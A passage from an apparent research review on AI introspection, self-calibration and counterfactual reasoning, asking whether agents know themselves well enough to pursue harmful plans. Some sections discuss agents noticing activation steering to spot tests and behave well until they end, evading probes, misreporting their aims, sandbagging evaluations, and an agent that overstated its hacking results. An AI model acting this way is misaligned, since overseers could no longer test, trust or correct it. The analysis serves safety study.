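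*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) similarly distinguishes leakage, where a disturbance carries through to the report, from access, where one part of the computation reads the state of another. It adds that an injection still active when a model reads the question may change how the model interprets it. In an initial comparison, two models did no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Pearson-Vogel's design avoids the problem of changing how the model interprets the question, but it can't rule out that the old pattern lingers and leaks into the answer.

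### Open models and closed ones

A year of follow-up experiments has not produced a clear answer. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. He also examined whether models give wrong answers because they have learned that an AI should deny having mental states. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of what looks like introspection.

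Results for Qwen2.5 72B are mixed. Singh and colleagues found that it almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured an accuracy of 55% without a background document and 79% to 94% with one, depending on the document. Either group could have reached the opposite conclusion by using the other's method.

Shiller's conclusion depends partly on who has the burden of proof. He assumes that people shouldn't expect training to produce introspection by default, so they should prefer a simpler explanation that fits the results. Someone who thought introspection was useful for predicting text might hold the simpler explanations to a higher standard. Shiller doesn't claim to have ruled introspection out. The most plausible candidates for it are large closed models, and outsiders can't run injection experiments on these without access to their activations. He argues that researchers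 inside the companies now have to show that their models are different.

The case for introspection in the closed models begins with Lindsey's finding that the two most capable models he tested did best in most of his tests. That might mean that introspection improves with general ability, and the best models are now much more capable than those two. However, performance on the detection test did not closely follow capability among the other Claude models. Singh and colleagues also point out that, if detection rates measured introspection, Llama 3.1 70B would be much better at it than Claude. Anyone who attributes Llama's score to mere sensitivity to oddness needs a reason not to explain Claude's the same way.

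A general mechanism for detecting anomalies would not explain why, in the experiment on recalled intentions, the pattern for bread in particular made Claude accept "bread" as its own word. In a separate test, Lindsey injected a word while Claude read an unrelated sentence. Claude could often name the injected word when asked what it was thinking about, and copy the sentence exactly when asked to do that instead. This is some evidence that Claude can keep its input separate from other internal states, though Lindsey doesn't find the result very surprising.

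In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that Claude can describe these patterns when asked what it is thinking about, and can change them on request. Claude also uses them to reason about things it doesn't write down. It is less able to report its other internal patterns.

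Claude's ability to put these patterns into words is not very surprising, because Gurnee and colleagues found them with a technique designed to pick out concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Its ability to change the patterns and reason with them matters more, since the technique doesn't guarantee either. But a model could do both without representing the patterns as its own states, so it is still unclear whether the second condition is met.

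*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. This conclusion fits the evidence on both open and closed models.

### What a harmful plan would gain

A crude internal alarm would help an agent with a harmful plan as much as true introspection would, if it went off at the right times.

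Such an alarm could help an agent recognise tests. Models increasingly notice when someone is evaluating them, and one proposed remedy is to alter their activations so that they don't notice. An agent that detected the alteration would have a clue that it was in a test, and could behave well until the test was over.

Even a weak ability to notice altered activations could be enough for an agent to detect testing if the tests were repeated. If developers alter its activations in ten tests and it has an independent 20% chance of noticing each time, the probability that it notices at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But the 20% figure comes from trials in which the prompt warned Claude about injections. At the 4% rate from trials without a warning, the probability falls to about 34%. It would fall further if the developers used concepts that the model was bad at noticing, because its failures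 would then not be independent.

If injections are rare, most of a model's reports of them can be false alarms. Suppose that developers interfere in one run out of every thousand, and that the Qwen model detects 39.9% of injections and raises a false alarm in 0.8% of normal runs. In 100,000 runs, it would correctly report about 40 of the 100 injections but raise about 800 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be right. An agent that did something drastic after each alarm, such as trying to escape, would nearly always be making a mistake. But even an alarm this unreliable could help an agent to hide if it responded by behaving well for a while, because it would lose very little by doing so.

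An agent might hide more easily from probes, the programs developers use to read activations, if it could deliberately control its internal states. The evidence so far suggests that Claude would be bad at this. When told not to think about aquariums, it usually still represented them more strongly than normal, which is what a probe would be used to detect.

An agent might also learn from introspection that its aims differ from those its developers intended, and then misreport them. Lindsey raises this possibility and suggests that researchers may need to build lie detectors to check what models report about themselves. But in his experiments he injected single concepts, such as bread or justice. It is still an open question whether models can notice more complex states, such as behavioral tendencies or preferences, including a desire to sabotage a project.

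None of these advantages is logically necessary for a harmful plan, and an agent does not need to detect changes to its activations if nobody is making any.

### Whether outside evidence would do as well

For most purposes, an agent could learn the same things about itself without introspection, from evidence available to anyone. Lindsey notes that a model with an injected concept may recognise its obsession after reading a few sentences of its own output. He doesn't count this as introspection, but an agent working for hours could correct its course just as well a few sentences later. Models may also rely on general reasoning in cases that look like introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, models were no better at predicting their own temperature setting than other models' settings.

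An agent with something to hide is at a disadvantage if it has to learn about itself from outside evidence, such as records of what it has said or done. Its overseers may already have read anything revealing that it wrote, and they can also forge the records. An agent that could recall its intentions would have some protection against such forgery. The protection is limited because developers who control the model's activations can forge the intentions too, as Lindsey did by injecting the concept "bread" into a model's activations.

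A language model's introspection is much less private than a person's, because anyone with access to the model's activations can examine them. Researchers studying the Qwen model could see a clear "yes" in its later layers even though it answered "no". An agent's private knowledge would help it most against overseers who read only its words or can't interpret its activations.

A model with access to outside evidence may not use it well. In a set of quick experiments, *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) let recent models use the web freely and write code to test their own abilities. The models barely changed their views of themselves, and most of the changes came from finding their training cutoff date and inferring that they must be a model released after it. Variengien suggests that models' views of themselves may come mainly from what their training text contains about earlier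 models. An agent that formed its self-view this way could keep underestimating itself even if it could consult a record of its own successes.

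## Experiments that ask models what they know and can do

Planning depends on how accurately an agent estimates its own chance of success, whether it learns its limits from introspection or from its past results. Researchers can test this accuracy by asking a model how likely it is to succeed at a task and then having it attempt the task. Models usually overestimate their chance of success on specific tasks, but some of the strongest models underestimate their factual knowledge or overall ability.

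### Confidence before a task

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on models' confidence in their own programming ability. In the first, they gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks each from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model estimated its chance of success before each task and attempted the task in a separate run. The researchers switched off the private reasoning that newer models do before replying, because a model could otherwise have used it to solve the whole task before giving its estimate.

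Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and the ability to tell the tasks apart seemed to improve too, although most of these models had lower AUROC scores than several of their rivals. The Llama and GPT models showed no such improvement as their ability rose, so it isn't safe to assume that more capable models will predict their own success more accurately.

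### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, a model received nine offers in a row, each a contract to do one programming task. If it accepted, it earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that there was a 50% chance that the model could do each one. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining every one. A model that could perfectly predict its own success would earn an average of 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 per series. The researchers ran 512 series, and in each one the model could see its earlier decisions and results.

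All the models stayed overconfident, even though they could do only half of the tasks. Their failures gave them good reason to lower their estimates. Suppose a model expects to succeed at 80% of tasks, accepts the first eight contracts and fails four. If its estimate were right, it would fail at least four of the eight only about 6% of the time.

Some models did learn to choose better. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

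Most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts, with little improvement in discriminatory power. Suppose a model faces 100 contracts, can do 50 of them, and has an AUROC of about 0.65. If it accepts the 90 it is most confident about, it might complete 47 and fail 43, for a profit of $4. If it accepts only the top 50, it might complete 32 and fail 18, for a profit of $14. The ranking is the same in both cases, but in the second the model turns down more contracts that it would have failed.

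Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were approximately rational, given their inflated estimates. Many models were also averse to risk, which can make up for overconfidence. If a model puts its chance of success at 60% but its real chance is 45%, it is right to decline a bet that looks good at 60%. This is a problem for inability arguments, since an agent that misjudges its abilities may still choose well if it is cautious enough.

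The models received feedback only on contracts they accepted. An overconfident agent in this position at least gets evidence of its mistake, but an underconfident one gets no evidence that it could have done the tasks it declined.

In this experiment, the models' stated estimates strongly predicted which contracts they would accept, though in general a stated estimate might not be the belief that guides a model's behaviour. Researchers can also test self-knowledge without asking for estimates. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a "Second Chance Game", in which a model sees a question it has answered before, but not its old answer. The experimenters tell it, truthfully or not, that it was wrong, and ask it to answer again. A model that can tell what it would have answered should choose a different answer. The paper reports evidence of limited metacognition, or knowledge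 of one's own knowledge.

### Confidence during longer work

Harmful plans would usually take more steps than a short Python task. In the third experiment, five OpenAI models and five Claude models worked as agents on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They could use tools up to 70 times per task, and after each use they estimated their chance of eventually solving the problem. This time four of the ten models could reason privately.

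For most models, the estimates didn't improve as the models learned more about each problem, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The models that could reason privately were no better than the others, and some were worse.

The Sonnet models' discriminatory power rose early in a task and then fell below its starting level. At first, their confidence grew faster on the problems they would solve than on the ones they would fail, but confidence on the failures later caught up. An agent like this would find it hardest to recognise a failing plan late in a task, after it had taken most of the risks. Several Sonnet models did much better when the researchers asked them to reflect on a finished answer, so they may have had useful information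 that they weren't using while they worked.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern on 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model wrote a solution, and another copy estimated the chance that the solution would work. The table gives the average estimates.

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | After the work was finished |
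|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work, but the assessors of finished solutions were confident again. The drop gave little warning of failure, because it was similar in size whether or not the solution worked. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the problems it solved than on those it didn't.

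The two studies' results for the middle of a task may differ because the researchers asked in different ways. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own prospects. Kaddour and colleagues told the assessor to consider whether the work showed signs of confusion, which unfinished work often does. The models and problems also differed.

Seeing a finished solution may make a model's judgement worse. All three models were slightly better at separating successes from failures before any work began than after it was finished (for Claude, the AUROC was 0.64 before and 0.55 after), though with only 100 problems, these differences could be due to chance. One example suggests how this might happen: an agent was asked to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, and its code failed. Before the work began, the assessor gave the agent a 45% chance of success because it might not know the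 exact name of an internal setting. An assessor that saw the finished code found it plausible and gave it an 82% chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the assessor to look for bugs before giving an estimate. One solution that also failed had added a missing field to a list, and the standard assessor gave it an 85% chance of success. The assessor that looked for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%.

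On average, looking for bugs made all three models less overconfident, but it didn't always make them better at spotting failures. GPT lowered its estimates by about 11 points for solutions that worked and 12 points for those that didn't, so it became less confident without getting better at telling them apart. Claude lowered its estimates by 8 points for working solutions and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini by 5 and 18. This suggests that those two did get better at telling them apart, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. If the difference is real, considering how a belief might be wrong can help a model judge whether to hold it.

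A simple statistical correction worked much better than bug-finding at fixing GPT's calibration. It uses past results to replace each stated confidence with the usual success rate at that confidence, and it cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. An agent with a good record of its own work could make the same correction. But the correction leaves tasks in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve GPT's discriminatory power, which was low (AUROC 0.58). After the correction, GPT would give most tasks a confidence near 35%, so it would attempt nearly all of them or nearly none, depending on the stakes.

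A second opinion from a different model might not help either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the problems, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs in finished solutions, they agreed on 44% of the problems, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

### What overconfidence means for risk

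Barkan and colleagues conclude that models' poor knowledge of their abilities currently limits several kinds of risk from misalignment. One is sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test, perhaps to seem harmless. To get a particular score, a sandbagging model has to know which questions it could answer. Suppose it believes it can answer 90 out of 100 questions and wants to get 50 right. It deliberately gets 40 of the 90 wrong and tries its best on the other 50. If it can really answer only 60 of the 90, it will get about 33 right. Barkan and colleagues think current models would score far enough below their target for developers to notice.

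They make a similar argument about agents that try to evade oversight or acquire resources, since failure has serious consequences in both cases. They also warn that calibration could improve quickly, and that some models learned to make better decisions after a few failures. They suggest measuring models' confidence on tests where a model tries to sneak harmful code past a monitor, to show how well it chooses when to try.

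The argument that harmful plans require self-knowledge is stronger for successful harm than for attempted harm. An overconfident agent makes attempts that a better-informed one would not, though developers are more likely to catch it. Overconfidence did not prevent a real hacking campaign in which an AI agent overstated its results. Finding that a model is overconfident therefore gives a developer reason to expect clumsy attempts, but not to rule attempts out.

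### Models that know more than they claim

Models can err in the opposite direction when asked which facts they know. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* because of a problem in finance. Investors sometimes test a model's forecasting by having it "predict" past events, but the test is invalid if the model remembers what happened. One safeguard is to ask the model whether it already knows the answer.

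The FinDendro benchmark contains 2,226 facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and the central bank's interest rate decisions. For most facts, a model had to pick the right value out of four. In another version, each value appeared twice, so that the model also had to state whether it knew the answer or was guessing.

A model could get many of these right without remembering anything, because some figures barely change from month to month. Qian and colleagues therefore measured knowledge on only 1,340 facts, excluding numerical facts where repeating last month's figure would have worked. They also scored interest-rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" gave no advantage. Chance performance was about 27%.

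| Model | Correct answers | Facts it claimed to know | Accuracy when it claimed to know | Accuracy when it said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The second column covers all 2,226 facts and the first only the 1,340, so the gap between them is approximate. The last column is better evidence. GPT-5 was right about most of the facts it said it didn't know. It was right about 75% of them for dates up to the third quarter of 2024, when its knowledge ended, and 33% for later dates, which is close to chance. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then correctly guessed $55.51.

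Part of this gap may come from the meaning of "know". Someone who is 75% sure of a share price might honestly say she doesn't know it. It is also easier to pick a price from a list of four than to recall it to the cent. The gap was largest for share prices, which are exact figures that few people would say they know. GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. Its claims were still informative, since it was right far more often about the facts it claimed to know.

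But the claims also depended on how the prompt was worded. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for predictions, it said 39% of the time that it already knew the outcome. When they told it to answer as if it were the month before the event, this fell to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. A developer who asks a model whether it knows something dangerous could therefore get a "no" even if the model would reliably pick the right answer.

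The two small Qwen models, by contrast, claimed to know about 70% of the facts but did only a little better than chance. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for events after mid-2021, but it claimed knowledge of events until early 2023.

Variengien found that much newer models underestimate their abilities. When he removed the usual background instructions and asked models which model they were, they correctly named their family, such as Claude, but not their size or version. He also asked them to estimate their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. The recent models' estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable public models, gave itself about the same score as Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

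### How a model can be overconfident and underconfident at once

A locksmith might open 50% of the doors she tries, while the average locksmith opens 40%. If she thinks she opens 70% and other locksmiths open 80%, she overestimates her success and underestimates her rank. She might also say she "knows" a lock only after opening ten of the same make, yet still expect to open the next unfamiliar one.

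Models can combine these errors in the same way, because each kind of estimate depends on different beliefs. A model's estimate of its rank depends on its beliefs about other models, which Variengien suspects come largely from training text about older ones. Whether it claims to know something depends partly on how sure it thinks it has to be to say so. Its estimate of whether it can do a particular task depends on how hard the task looks. A model that overlooks the difficult part of a programming problem will be too confident of solving it, wherever it ranks itself.

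Some of the difference may also be due to progress in the models. The newest models in Barkan's experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a year older than Variengien's. Offering the nine contracts to the latest models would help show whether they underestimate themselves on specific tasks as well.

An agent deciding whether to pursue a harmful plan would weigh the stakes against its estimated chance of success at that particular task, so that estimate matters most. But a low opinion of its general ability could keep the agent from ever making the estimate. If it thinks it is no better than the models of two years ago, it may not consider an ambitious plan at all.

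### What training for calibration teaches

Developers can train models to give better estimates. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what models learn from such training in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct answer. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories left out of training.

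Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the researchers used a probe to read each model's confidence from its activations, and the correlation was 0.73. Part of this improvement could come from the change in measurement.

The trained models had learned to track two different things. One was accuracy. The other was consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one answer, whether or not that answer is right:

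consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities) / log(number of options)

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options. If a model gives one of four answers a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is about 0.88. If it gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, its consistency is about 0.08. If the 97% answer is wrong, the model's accuracy on that question is 1%, but its consistency is still 0.88. A model that uses consistency to predict its accuracy will therefore predict high accuracy on questions it almost always gets wrong.

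In medicine, the confidence of one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was much too confident on many questions where it reliably picked the same wrong answer. In arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and only 0.84 with consistency.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used calculations whose difficulty fell between that of calculations the models had trained on, while the medical test covered fields separate from those in training, such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy. Across individual questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.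 Models also learned to use consistency early in training and to track accuracy later.

Yax and colleagues compare the ability to track accuracy with what an outside observer could learn. A model that sees which questions it gets right can learn which topics it is good and bad at, but this record is of little help with topics it doesn't cover. Consistency can be informative even on an unfamiliar topic, because answers that vary when a question is repeated are a sign of uncertainty. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, that sign is missing.

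If larger agents learn in the same way, training would help them notice when they are guessing, including in unfamiliar situations. It wouldn't help them much with firm but false beliefs about things outside their experience, such as the belief that a convincing decoy is a real target. The experiment can't settle whether larger agents learn this way, because the models it tested were small and had to answer without written reasoning. Written reasoning might have let them check a firm belief against other things they knew.

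### Comparisons with people

Li and colleagues compared models with people in *AwarenessBench*, which tests 15 abilities, including judging the limits of one's knowledge and one's confidence. These two tests used 453 expert-level questions. The model answered each question and, in a separate conversation, said whether it knew how to solve it. They tested 18 models, the most recent from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave a shorter version to 36 engineers, PhD students and high-school students.

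The best model scored slightly higher on the benchmark as a whole than the engineers, who were the best human group. But even the weakest human group scored 18% higher than the median model on metacognition and 51% higher on self-awareness. More advanced models generally had higher overall scores, but they tended to do worse on a simple test of self-explanation, which asked them to solve a puzzle and then list the facts they had used.

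These comparisons probably exaggerate how much better people know their limits than models do. The human self-awareness score combines the knowledge-boundary test with a test of recognising one's own writing, on which the researchers gave everyone 100% because people found it so easy. The metacognition score includes a questionnaire that counts rating oneself highly as good metacognition, so overconfidence could raise it. A model can also score well on the knowledge-boundary test without being able to tell which questions it can solve. If it answers 20% of the questions correctly but always says that it can't solve them, it scores 80%, because it is right about all its failures.

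Other evidence suggests that people aren't clearly better than models. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for their programming tasks, but they cite experiments by Cash and colleagues with trivia and hand-drawn pictures. In those experiments, models separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the researchers on those experiments, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that it is still unclear how AI systems estimate their confidence, and that they seem not to introspect, "at least not skillfully".

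Barkan and colleagues also point to evidence that most people are poorly calibrated and only a few are very well calibrated. People with ordinary self-knowledge have carried out many harmful plans, so a model probably doesn't need exceptional self-knowledge to carry one out.

### Forecasting the world and forecasting oneself

Models' forecasts of world events are evidence that their poor estimates of their own success don't come from a general weakness with probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two sides were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led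 by 20 points.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a similar result from the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July 2026 that AI agents were statistically level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. He had doubted a year earlier that language models were suited to forecasting, and has since changed his mind. (He has also been working with an AI forecasting company.)

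The AI forecasters had more help than the models in most of the self-knowledge experiments. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary leading model inside a program that takes it through a long research process. Barkan's models had to give an estimate for each Python task without research or private reasoning. Teamwork and selection also helped the AI forecasters on Metaculus. Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI forecaster, and that a team of all 274 AI forecasters trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

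Help of this kind isn't always enough. Kaddour's assessors could read the project's files and history, and Variengien's models could search the web and test themselves, yet both groups still misjudged their abilities. One likely reason is that there are few public records of a new model's performance, and most of what the model has read is about its predecessors. Someone forecasting elections or share prices has good records to use in working out how often similar things have happened.

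An agent could get around this by forecasting its own success as it would any other event. It would keep a log of its attempts, look up how often it had succeeded at similar tasks, and adjust for what was different about the next one. Current systems could do each of these, at least for tasks they can practise. The adjustment is the hardest part, because the agent can't tell from its average success rate which step will fail. But AI forecasters closed most of a 20-point gap with professionals in about a year, so an argument that models can't carry out harmful plans because they currently misjudge themselves could become outdated just as quickly.

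## Benchmarks of counterfactual reasoning and of testing beliefs

An agent that misjudges its chances might still catch its mistakes by asking how its beliefs could be wrong. It has to work out what would be different if a belief were false, then look for evidence of that difference. The locksmith does both when she checks for the sticking that waisted pins would cause before going any further.

Researchers mostly study these skills separately. Models have been weak at inferring hidden facts and at revising beliefs when given new evidence, but they have quickly become good at finding errors in others' work.

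### Inferring what is hidden

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that many tests of counterfactual reasoning don't require it. If a question states every relevant fact, a model can change one and work out what follows, which is only reasoning about an intervention. A true counterfactual question leaves something hidden, so the model must also infer the hidden part from what happened. This inference is called abduction, and it is the first of Pearl's three steps of counterfactual reasoning.

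They wrote their questions about short computer programs. One program takes a number x, which the model can see, and a random whole number r from 2 to 8, which it can't:

- If x is 15 or less, the result is r − x.
- If x is more than 15 and r is less than 5, the result is x + r.
- If x is more than 15 and r is at least 5, the result is r × x.

Suppose the program ran with x = 10 and returned −6, and the model is asked what it would have returned with x = 20. The model has to infer that r was 4, because 4 − 10 = −6. It then changes x to 20, keeps r at 4, and gets 20 + 4 = 24. A model that assumes r = 6 gets 120.

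A program's output can be consistent with more than one hidden value. If this program returned only the remainder after dividing its result by 3, the run with x = 10 would return 0, and r could be either 4 or 7. The complete answer for x = 20 would then be "0 or 2".

With code, the researchers can check each step, because they know the hidden number, r, and can run the program with any input. They can also ask the same question with r revealed, which removes only the need for abduction. OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25% to 40% less accurate when r was hidden. On programs with loops, most models without built-in reasoning answered fewer than 10% of the counterfactual questions correctly, though they could answer over 70% correctly when they knew r.

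When Vashishtha and colleagues read the models' written reasoning, they found that some models assumed an arbitrary value for r, some got lost in unnecessary cases, and others tried every possible value. Trying every value is slow but sound for finding a number between 2 and 8, so counting it as a failure seems harsh. Assuming a value is a mistake because it ignores the evidence from the actual run.

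Abduction matters for planning even if the planner never considers how past events could have gone differently. For example, a locksmith whose pick fails has to infer what kind of lock she is facing before she can choose what to try next.

### Why reinforcement learning transferred

Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small Qwen models on programs with simple branches, like the one above. In imitation training, a model learned to reproduce solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it tried to solve the problems itself and earned a reward only for exactly correct answers. The table gives the percentage of questions that the 7-billion-parameter model answered exactly right.

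| Test questions | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs like those in training | 14% | 59% | 68% |
| Longer programs with more branches | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| Programs with three hidden numbers | 18% | 23% | 36% |
| Programs with a type of loop absent from training | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, also improved the model's answers to word problems, such as working out the cost of an office party with an unstated service fee, even though the model had trained only on code.

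Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that the imitators had memorised what abduction looks like in simple cases. When the inference became harder, they went back to guessing or reasoning in circles. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept inferring the hidden number first, and their remaining errors were mostly in calculation. This makes sense because imitators are trained to produce text that resembles a good solution, while the other models were rewarded only for correct answers, however good their reasoning looked.

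The transfer was limited, since even the better-trained model failed 92% of the loop questions. But o4-mini, which OpenAI had released before the study, got 74% of them exactly right. So poor abduction is a weak basis for an inability argument, especially because developers already use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Long chains of consequences

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models on open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions about science, history and society, which they took mainly from public forums and rewrote.

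Such questions have no single correct answer, so GPT-5.4 scored the reasoning. It split each answer into separate claims and turned them into a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It then gave two scores. The process score is the share of arrows that the answer's text clearly supports, so an answer that supports 13 of its 20 arrows scores 65%. The rubric score rates the answer against criteria written for that question, such as whether it covers the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two.

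GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11%. The other four models scored between 52% and 56%. Wang and colleagues also counted the types of error in answers that scored below 60, and one answer could contain several types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Example for a world without smartphones | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
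| Drifting from the premise | People order taxis through an app | 15% | 30% | 36–39% |
| Causal gap | Elections turn out differently, with no steps in between | 49% | 61% | 60–70% |
| Broken chain | Separate stories about phones, shops and politics never connect | 42% | 41% | 37–55% |
| Missing mechanism | Cameras "would have developed differently", with no account of how | 19% | 35% | 30–57% |

Causal gaps were the most common error for every model. In a plan, a causal gap would mean expecting the first step to lead to the last without knowing how. But an agent carrying out a plan has an advantage over a model writing an essay, because it can see what each step did before taking the next.

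An answer that clearly explained a false mechanism could get a perfect process score, so the scores don't measure how often the models were right about the world. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a third of the reasoning was wrong. GPT-5.4 was strictly instructed to reject any arrow that the text left implicit, and some unsupported arrows were its own mistakes, as human checkers found that about one arrow in ten was invalid.

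GPT-5.4 may have favoured the winner when judging, since OpenAI made both models. But when Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, the six models ranked in the same order and their scores changed by only 0.63 points on average. The original scores also correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters).

The same six models scored 77% to 86% on CounterBench, which asks counterfactual questions with definite answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first on CounterBench but fourth on WhatIfBench, so success at one kind of counterfactual question does not reliably predict success at another. All these results are somewhat dated because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

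### Thinking of an explanation and giving it up

A planner that encounters something unexpected has to think of what might have caused it. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in eight language models, using 27 existing datasets on subjects from medicine to cybersecurity. None of the models was among the strongest available in late 2026.

The models were much better at recognising a good explanation than at thinking of one. On one set of everyday stories, they chose the right explanation from a list 85% of the time on average, but wrote an acceptable one only 38% of the time. Lucky guesses from the list explain part of the gap. But an agent isn't given a list of the ways its plan could fail, so whether it would suspect a decoy depends more on whether it can think of that possibility unprompted.

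Models did worst when they had to collect evidence themselves. In tests on failures in cloud computing systems, the best model found the cause only 10% of the time. Models also asked fewer useful questions as an investigation went on. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of relevant actions fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last one measured, partly because only the harder cases lasted that long.

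Salimi and colleagues also tested whether models revise their answers as new evidence arrives. They gave each model evidence from 50 hacking cases, with 15 to 25 items per case spread over four to six turns, and asked it after each turn to name the group responsible. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group after every turn.

Most of the answers that the models stuck to were wrong. The reported scores imply that the models began with the wrong suspect in about 326 runs and ended with the right one in only 7 of those. Changing suspects often did not help the smallest Qwen model, which changed its answer in 48% of its runs and never finished with the right one.

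Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation, but their experiment doesn't distinguish anchoring from ignorance. A model that knows little about a hacking group can't name it, however much evidence it gets.

The researchers also switched off the models' private reasoning for this test, or set it to the minimum, which could have greatly affected the results. In *CodeHacker* (2026), where models try to find faults in computer programs, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded 65% of the time with its reasoning on and 24% with it off. The hacking test may therefore be a poor measure of how well agents revise their beliefs in ordinary use, when they can reason before acting.

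### Looking for a counterexample

A more demanding way to test a belief is to construct a case in which it fails. A counterexample to the claim that a program always works is a permitted input for which the program gives the wrong output. Researchers can check a proposed counterexample by running the program, so they don't need another model to judge the answer.

In early 2025, language models were very bad at finding counterexamples to incorrect programs. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 324 subtly wrong programs from programming contests. The best models found counterexamples for fewer than 9%, though one of them, o3-mini, could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch, judging by its contest rating. Showing o3-mini a correct program for comparison barely helped.

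The best models are now far better at finding inputs that break faulty programs. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,046 programs that had passed all of a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. With one attempt at each program, every model broke fewer than half. A few months later, *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same programs, again with one attempt at each. GPT-5.5 broke 77% and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67%. On the second paper's full set of programs, which included easier ones, they broke 82% and 76%.

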